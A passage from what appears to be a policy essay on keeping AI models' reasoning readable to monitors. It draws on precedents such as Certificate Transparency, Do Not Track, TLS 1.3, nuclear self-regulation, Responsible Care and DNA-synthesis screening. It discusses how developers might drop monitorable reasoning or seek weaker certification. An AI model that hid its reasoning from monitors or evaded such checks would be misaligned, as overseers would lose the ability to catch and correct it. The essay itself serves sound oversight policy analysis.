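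Google now plans to make logging part of issuing a certificate, so that an authority can't issue one without publishing it. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a design in which an authority signs the root of a tree of certificates, and each website presents a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. Laboratories could adopt a weaker version by publishing a hash of each model's architecture and training settings when training starts. Competitors would learn nothing from the hash, and an evaluator could later use it to check that the company had not rewritten the record, though not that the record was true in the first place.

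### Do Not Track

Do Not Track let users ask websites not to track them, through a message their browser could send with each page request. If users trusted sites to respect the message, they would have less reason to block all advertising, which would help every site that depended on it. But a site that ignored the message kept the extra income from targeted advertising, while the resulting distrust hurt the whole industry.

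Users had almost no way to detect a breach. They could see that a site had stored an identifier in their browser, but not what its servers did with the data. The specification let a site report its own tracking status, and users had to trust that report.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, set up a working group on the Do Not Track signal in 2011. Its members largely settled the signal's format by 2013, but they could not agree on what a website had to do when it received one. Privacy groups wanted sites to stop collecting most of the data, while many advertisers were willing only to stop using it to target advertisements. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) eventually defined practices to which a server "may claim adherence", but no site was required to make that claim.

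In 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers objected that the signal was supposed to express a user's choice. Yahoo said it would ignore the signal from that browser, and Roy Fielding, one of the specification's editors, wrote a patch that made the widely used Apache web server do the same. The objection had some merit, because a default does not show what a user wants. But respecting the signal, which was cheap when only the few people who looked for the setting sent it, could also have cost advertisers a lot once a major browser sent it for everyone by default.

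The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, left the W3C's Do Not Track talks in 2013. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that the W3C promised to continue "with renewed momentum", though a former co-chair was doubtful. Twitter and Pinterest honoured the Do Not Track signal, but as Cookie Law's *The End of Do Not Track* pointed out, they had to decide for themselves what that meant. By 2018, all the major browsers could send the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018).

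Browsers had added the Do Not Track setting, but most websites did not honor it. The W3C closed its Do Not Track working group on 17 January 2019, citing too little use and no sign of planned support. Apple removed the setting from Safari the next month. The University of Oxford's *do not track* (2020) notes that trackers could even combine the setting with other details of a browser to identify its user.

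Global Privacy Control, which like Do Not Track tells sites about a user's preference, did better once it had legal force. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including one that it had ignored the signal. The message is about as simple as Do Not Track's, but California had defined what sites must do in response and could punish those that didn't comply.

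AI developers' promises to keep reasoning readable have most of the same weaknesses. The dispute over Microsoft's default suggests that companies may sincerely support such promises while they are easy to keep, then drop them when keeping them becomes harder.

### TLS 1.3

The history of TLS 1.3 is more awkward for defenders of readable reasoning, because a standards body deliberately removed a means of monitoring. TLS encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. Older versions allowed RSA key exchange, in which the browser used the server's long-term public key to encrypt a secret for the connection. Anyone with the matching private key could decrypt recorded traffic, even years later. Banks gave copies of their private keys to security devices, which could then read traffic inside the banks' networks and look for malware or stolen data. But a thief who obtained one of these keys could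 also read recorded traffic.

The IETF's solution was forward secrecy, which uses a new key for each connection and then discards it, so someone who steals the long-term key cannot decrypt old traffic. The shared good was users' confidence that recorded conversations would stay private. A company could gain by abandoning forward secrecy because it could then monitor its own network more easily. According to the security firm Rapid7 (2016), the working group dropped RSA key exchange from the draft standard in mid-2014.

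Banks objected more than two years later, in September 2016. Andrew Kennedy's *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, a letter from a US financial industry group, asked the IETF to delay the standard until it had a workable solution for companies that monitor their own traffic. These companies could instead intercept each connection, decrypt it and re-encrypt it, but Kennedy argued that this would add delay, complexity and risk. He also wrote that a bank could dismiss an employee who evaded its controls but would still be liable for failing to keep legally required records of the employee's messages.

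The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) replied "no", explaining, "We're trying to build a more secure internet." He added that the group had removed the feature about a dozen drafts earlier.

Supporters of monitoring then proposed a compromise. In a draft by Green and others, a server would reuse one key for many connections and share it with the company's monitoring devices. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that users could not tell this version from the secure one. The IETF declined to standardise it. *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, written by a participant in the debate, says that after more than a year the group had found no consensus even to begin work.

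The banks' group took the idea to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which published a variant called eTLS, or "enterprise TLS", in October 2018. ETSI (2018) said data centres needed it to troubleshoot, comply with the law and detect attacks. The IETF complained that the name would confuse people about how secure the variant was, and ETSI agreed to rename it Enterprise Transport Security.

The variant was hard for outsiders to detect. ETSI called for a notice telling users that somebody else might be able to read the traffic, and *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman* (Gillmor, 2018) proposed that browsers and other programs refuse such connections. *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* (Popov, 2018) pointed out that ETSI allowed servers to omit the notice in "some essential circumstances", and that operators might treat the risk of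 refusal as one of them. Gillmor's draft expired without becoming a standard. Browsers adopted TLS 1.3 without the feature the banks wanted, but the IETF could not stop a bank from using ETSI's variant on its own servers.

The IETF had a strong reason to remove RSA key exchange, because a thief who stole the key a bank used to monitor its traffic could read that traffic too. AI developers could similarly argue for dropping readable reasoning because a different design is better overall, but readable reasoning carries much less risk of this kind. A laboratory can keep the text on its own systems and show it only to monitors and evaluators, though it still has to protect the text from theft.

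The banks objected too late. People who rely on chains of thought would need to be involved while laboratories are choosing architectures, before anyone trains a frontier model. ETSI's role also suggests that a laboratory that failed a strict monitorability test could look for an organisation with an easier test and display that organisation's certificate instead. The owner of the strict standard should therefore register the standard's name and mark as trademarks, so that nobody can sell a weaker certificate under them.

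### Why an unreadable model still works

Many internet standards are partly self-enforcing because even a selfish company needs interoperability, meaning that its products work with everyone else's. A browser that encrypted traffic in its own way could not open most websites, and its users would leave. By contrast, a model with unreadable reasoning still answers questions and writes code for its customers, who may notice no difference except that it is faster or cheaper.

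However, interoperability alone did not protect the safeguard in any of the three cases. Unlogged certificates worked until Chrome began rejecting them. Websites that ignored Do Not Track loaded normally, and eTLS was designed to work with ordinary browsers. Certificate Transparency succeeded because Google made a safety rule a condition of interoperability. Somebody could do the same for AI, for example by refusing to connect any agent whose developer lacks a current certificate from an evaluator.

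Such a rule would be harder to apply than Chrome's. A browser can check whether a log's signature is valid in a fraction of a second. Software could check an evaluator's certificate just as quickly, but the evaluator's judgement would depend on test scores that scientists may dispute.

A bigger difference is that a laboratory can gain a great deal from a secret model that helps its own researchers. A certificate authority gains little by issuing a public certificate in secret, because the certificate's value comes from strangers' browsers accepting it. Chrome exempts certificates from a company's own internal authority, which is reasonable because the risk stays mostly inside the company. The same exemption for internal AI models would exclude some of the most capable ones from the rules.

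### Who could act as the gatekeeper

A gatekeeper for AI might not need to be as big as Chrome. In the four-laboratory example, a laboratory gains 3 units a period by dropping readable reasoning. If it earns 40 units a period from all its customers, a gatekeeper that controlled access to more than 7.5% of that business could remove the incentive by refusing the laboratory's unreadable models. If half the affected customers bought the same models elsewhere, the threshold would rise to 15%. Stark and colleagues found that some people who saw Chrome's warnings bypassed them or switched browsers, so even Chrome depended on most sites complying before it began enforcing the rule.

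Cloud providers are the most obvious candidates. They sell access to many companies' models and rent laboratories the computers used to train and run models internally. A provider could therefore make outside checks of internal models a condition of its contract, whereas a browser-style check would cover only finished products. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google develops its own frontier models. To enforce the condition, a provider would often have to refuse service to a company it partly owned or competed with. Some developers also run their own data centres.

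Google had conflicting roles in Certificate Transparency too. It wrote the protocol, ran logs and decided which logs Chrome would trust, and Chrome's rules in 2018 required a timestamp from at least one Google log. Keeler wrote in 2025 that Firefox still took its list of trusted logs from Google's. But Google had a strong interest in catching bad certificates, because attackers used them against its own users. A cloud provider, by contrast, earns money when customers use a popular model, whether or not the model's reasoning is readable. If it set a rule on readability, it would have to apply the rule equally to its own models. It would also have to decide separately from other providers, because an agreement between them could raise competition problems.

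Large buyers have less control over laboratories but fewer conflicts of interest. The legal duties that made banks want to read their own traffic might also make them want to read the reasoning of AI agents that trade or talk to clients for them. A bank could ask for an evaluator's certificate and for access to the agent's reasoning after an incident. A laboratory could easily refuse one bank, as the IETF refused the whole industry. The bank would have a better chance if it asked before signing a large contract.

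Insurers could charge more to cover an agent whose reasoning nobody can read, partly because they would struggle to find out who was responsible for a loss. They are used to judging other companies' precautions and have no AI product of their own to favour. But they need records of past accidents to set a sensible price, and AI agents have not been widely used for long. They can also influence only companies that want insurance. A well-funded laboratory could cover ordinary losses itself, and no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes.

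Any of these gatekeepers could copy Chrome's gradual approach. A cloud provider might first list certified models more prominently in its catalogue, then require certificates from developers that had hidden a loss of monitorability, and finally require them for every new frontier model. Older models would keep working, so customers would not have to replace a system immediately. At the last stage, the provider would still have to be willing to reject a model that many customers wanted.

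## Precedents from industrial safety and biosecurity

Insurers, large customers and regulators have already acted as gatekeepers in industries where one company's carelessness could anger the public at all the others. American nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and companies that make DNA to order each set up a self-regulation scheme. The nuclear scheme probably made plants safer. Members of the chemical scheme cut their pollution no faster than other companies, and the DNA scheme left a gap that governments are only now starting to close.

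### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but it hardened public opinion against every nuclear plant in the country, including the well-run ones. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* because all the operators could now lose the right to run their plants if there was a second accident at any one of them.

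The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year to police safety at their own plants, although no law required them to. The commentator Jack Devanney gives a financial reason. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors must help pay for the rest. But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor, compared with more than $150 million now, so fear of the public and the regulator probably mattered more at the time.

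Shared fate gives a company a reason to want careful competitors, but not always a reason to be careful itself. In the four-laboratory example, a laboratory that drops readable reasoning gains 3 units even after counting the harm to itself. But each of its rivals loses 6.3 units, so each would accept a burden of up to that much for an inspection scheme, like INPO's, that prevented the breach.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some of its members are experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who know where a plant's weaknesses are likely to be. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, the industry helps develop the standards but INPO has the final say. INPO grades each plant and keeps the report confidential. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure has led to changes of leadership and even shutdowns.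 INPO did not have this authority at first. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and it grew stronger only after senior executives reviewed how it worked.

Much of the pressure comes from other chief executives. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference where chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst. Claims Journal (2010) reported that attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is compulsory and that the executives responsible for poor performers have to answer for them. Michael Morris, whose company owned one nuclear station and dozens of other power plants, said he always knew what was going on at the nuclear station but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

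The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance, and Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would be almost impossible to insure. A higher premium penalises only the careless operator. In a presentation at Stanford's CISAC, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed insurance rates, numerical grades and industry pressure among the sources of accountability. He also stressed INPO's independence from its members.

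### The regulator in the background

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, could close a plant regardless of what its owner thought of INPO. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to give the NRC its assessment of a plant. Each time, the NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Every utility knew that INPO could share its assessments with the NRC, so INPO rarely needed to do so.

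INPO also helped the NRC, because INPO's inspectors could ask plants for excellence while the agency could enforce only its rules. Plant staff may also speak more freely to a visiting engineer from another plant than to a government official. The two bodies still work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

The evidence that INPO worked is good but not conclusive. The United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979. Camacho reports in the E&E News article *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US utility with a nuclear plant is now a member, which leaves researchers with no outsiders to compare the members with. According to the same article, MIT research in 1998 therefore used a model, and found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more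 time at full power. The NRC was tightening its own rules over the same years, so it is hard to separate its effect from INPO's.

INPO and the NRC also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had been growing for years without either organization noticing.

Nuclear operators had two advantages. Safety spending soon saved them money, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million by the estimate of INPO's Jeff Place. Most utilities in the 1980s also had a regional monopoly, so they could spend more on safety without losing customers to a cheaper plant and share what they learned without helping a competitor.

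Newer companies may not feel the same pressure. Camacho reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place said that INPO had set up a committee to hear what newcomers need but had hardly communicated with some of them, many of which are developing very small reactors. A start-up that stays out would still benefit from the older operators' reputation and could ruin it.

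### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a company could do little about the decline alone.

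In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year. The association had never expelled anyone for falling short, and one board member described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

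King and Lenox tested the programme using emissions data that US law required factories to report, whether or not their owners participated. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 participating firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and participants owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction.

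Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members improved no faster than non-members. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly. That difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. They also warned that their models explained only a small part of the variation in emissions, and that members might have reported their pollution more accurately.

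The whole industry's emissions fell by almost half over the period, so any member could have pointed to a large reduction of its own and credited Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme acted as a smoke screen, because careful and careless companies could both claim membership, which made it harder for outsiders to tell them apart.

A later study of a longer period, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found worse results. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods to separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company that joined it. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year. The same economists also found evidence that membership made accidents less likely.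 One possible explanation is that an accident does serious harm to the company itself, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours.

### What outside certification changed

When Lenox's findings made news in 2002, an industry spokesman replied in Duke's student newspaper that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification.

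Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with other plants before and after third-party certification began. They found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions, although certification should have helped if the problem was that nobody checked.

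The most likely reason is that the auditors were certifying a management system. They checked that a company had procedures for reducing pollution and followed them, so a company could pass while polluting as much as before. Audits that check an AI developer against its own safety framework, as Illinois will require, could have the same problem, because a developer could follow its procedure for reviewing losses of monitorability and still approve every loss.

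The trade association still presents the programme as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) says that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen 45% since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, so a reader cannot tell how much emissions would have fallen without the programme.

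King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that they also need impartial checks and a way to change their own rules. Responsible Care added impartial checks but did little to strengthen discipline among its members.

Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study with AI developers today, because it depended on comparable figures from members and non-members, going back to before the programme began. If developers signed an agreement on readable reasoning in 2027, researchers could judge its effect only with monitorability scores from earlier models and from companies that had not signed.

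### Gene-synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply the parts of a dangerous virus. To prevent this, many screen each order against a list of worrying sequences and check who the customer is. The company pays for the screening, but almost everyone else benefits from it. Of the three cases, this is the closest to AI developers' commercial problem, because a company that skips screening can charge less than one that does it.

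Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* put their share of the world's capacity at about 80%. The IGSC now also has members in Britain and China, and it still puts its share at about 80%. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) points out that a company has to show it can screen when it joins, but nobody tests it again.

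The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, infers from the consortium's figure that about one order in five goes unscreened, but EBRC says the true percentage is unknown. A company's share of capacity may differ from its share of orders, and some companies outside the consortium may screen.

The cost is modest but hard to recover. Free software is available for checking sequences, but checking customers costs more because somebody may have to look up a buyer's employer and publications. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study that put this cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. If a new customer spends $200 and the company makes a 10% profit, the human check would take 70% of that $20 profit and the AI-assisted check 6%. Cheaper checks reduce the temptation to skip them, and better training methods could similarly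 lower the monitorability tax.

Even when screening costs little, a company may skip it if it sees no benefit. IFP notes that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, and that investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) found that some companies skip screening to save money and gain a market advantage by doing so. Shared fate is a motive here too. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports that industry representatives fear even a near miss could devastate every company's reputation. Even so, some of the roughly 200 providers do not screen.

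Hovde and colleagues also interviewed DNA companies and their customers, nearly all of whom said that the biggest burden of screening was not knowing how much was enough. Companies worried that they were spending more than their competitors. A clear standard could therefore save money for companies that already screen, and may do the same for AI developers that test for monitorability by their own methods.

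There has been no attack, so the evidence on whether screening works comes from test orders. IFP says that a 2025 study with a disputed method and several unpublished studies all suggest that a determined buyer could still get around the checks. Voluntary screening has probably stopped some dangerous orders, but after seventeen years it can still be evaded.

### From voluntary screening to rules

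Government action on DNA screening came slowly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening from private software in the mid-2000s to federal guidance and then to conditions on research funding. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a tool that NIST has verified, and keep records for at least eight years.

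NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* contrasts the new policy with the 2024 rules, under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. NIST will test suppliers with realistic orders. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. A supplier that sells only to private customers can still ignore the policy. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening to the rest of the market. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) last listed the House bill as in committee.

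Britain and the EU are at an earlier stage. IFP reported in June that Britain had made mandatory screening a priority and that the EU's Biotech Act included a screening provision. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to spread screening without a treaty. In a small sign of this, a German provider that IFP spoke to had already adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

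Many of the companies that screen nucleic acid synthesis orders want a mandate, because it would stop companies that don't screen from undercutting them. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from June, also calls for a mandate. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it but has not asked Congress for an equivalent rule on readable AI reasoning.

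IFP advises against publishing a list of the DNA suppliers that screen, and this part of its strategy would not suit AI. Its modelling suggests that screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing, but that the value rises quickly once more than 50% to 60% take part. The target is more than 80% of companies by 2030, which *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeated in November. Incomplete coverage can work because a criminal doesn't know which suppliers screen. An AI laboratory, however, has to know which of its rivals are keeping their models' reasoning readable, or it cannot tell whether to go on doing so itself.

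### How AI developers compare

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Gene synthesis | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | A few dozen utilities, all in INPO | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 firms | About 200 providers, some in the IGSC | Perhaps 5 to 15 near the frontier |
| Visibility of breaches | High for visiting inspectors | Fairly high for emissions, because the law requires reports | Low without test orders | Low, and mostly dependent on the company or a leak |
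| Shared fate after an accident | Strong, through public opinion, regulation and shared liability | Moderate, through reputation | Feared but untested | Strong after a catastrophe, probably weak after a small accident |
| Outside inspection | INPO and the NRC | None at first, certification of management systems from 2005 | A test on joining, with NIST testing to come in the US | Voluntary reviews, and some required access in the EU |
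| Legal backing | Strong, since the NRC can close a plant | Pollution law, but nothing behind the codes | Conditions on US research funding, with wider bills pending | Mostly duties to disclose |
| Competition for customers | Little | Strong | Strong | Strong |

There are fewer AI developers than firms in any of the three industries, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. In most other ways they resemble gene-synthesis companies. They compete for the same customers, outsiders can rarely see a breach, and no disaster has yet made the danger obvious to everyone. A disaster would not guarantee a better scheme, though, since Bhopal led to a code under which companies graded themselves, whereas Three Mile Island led to inspections.

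An accident at one company is also less certain to hurt the others in AI than in nuclear power. When one company's agent breaks into somebody's servers, a competitor may gain customers by advertising that its own agents are easier to monitor. A utility in 1979 had nothing similar to gain from another's accident. The fear of being punished together should be strongest for the catastrophes that most worry defenders of readable reasoning, but a manager who thinks such a catastrophe unlikely will not give it much weight.

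AI developers most lack an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The European Commission comes closest, but it has no minimum standard for monitorability to enforce. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations without a regulator to back it could end up like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, and attract the least careful companies.

Unlike INPO, it would also have to draw its inspectors from third-party evaluators such as METR, because laboratories would be unlikely to let a competitor's engineers spend two weeks in their offices. INPO's private ranking would be easier to copy. Chief executives could see how their companies ranked on an agreed set of monitorability tests without learning anything about one another's designs, though their competition lawyers would want to attend.

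Governments could strengthen shared fate with a liability pool like the nuclear industry's. In the example, each defection does 20 units of harm to people outside the industry. If the four laboratories had to split the bill for that harm equally, the defector would owe 5, turning its gain of 3 into a loss of 2. Each rival would lose 11.3 instead of 6.3, which would almost double its incentive to pay for inspections. A pool could also cover a larger disaster than any single company could afford.

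A pool's weakness is that the careless laboratory pays only a quarter of the cost. If dropping readable reasoning brought in 13 units of business instead of 10, the laboratory would again come out ahead, by 1 unit. The nuclear industry reduces this problem by charging badly run plants more for insurance. An AI pool could similarly base each laboratory's contribution on its monitorability score, provided an independent party did the scoring.
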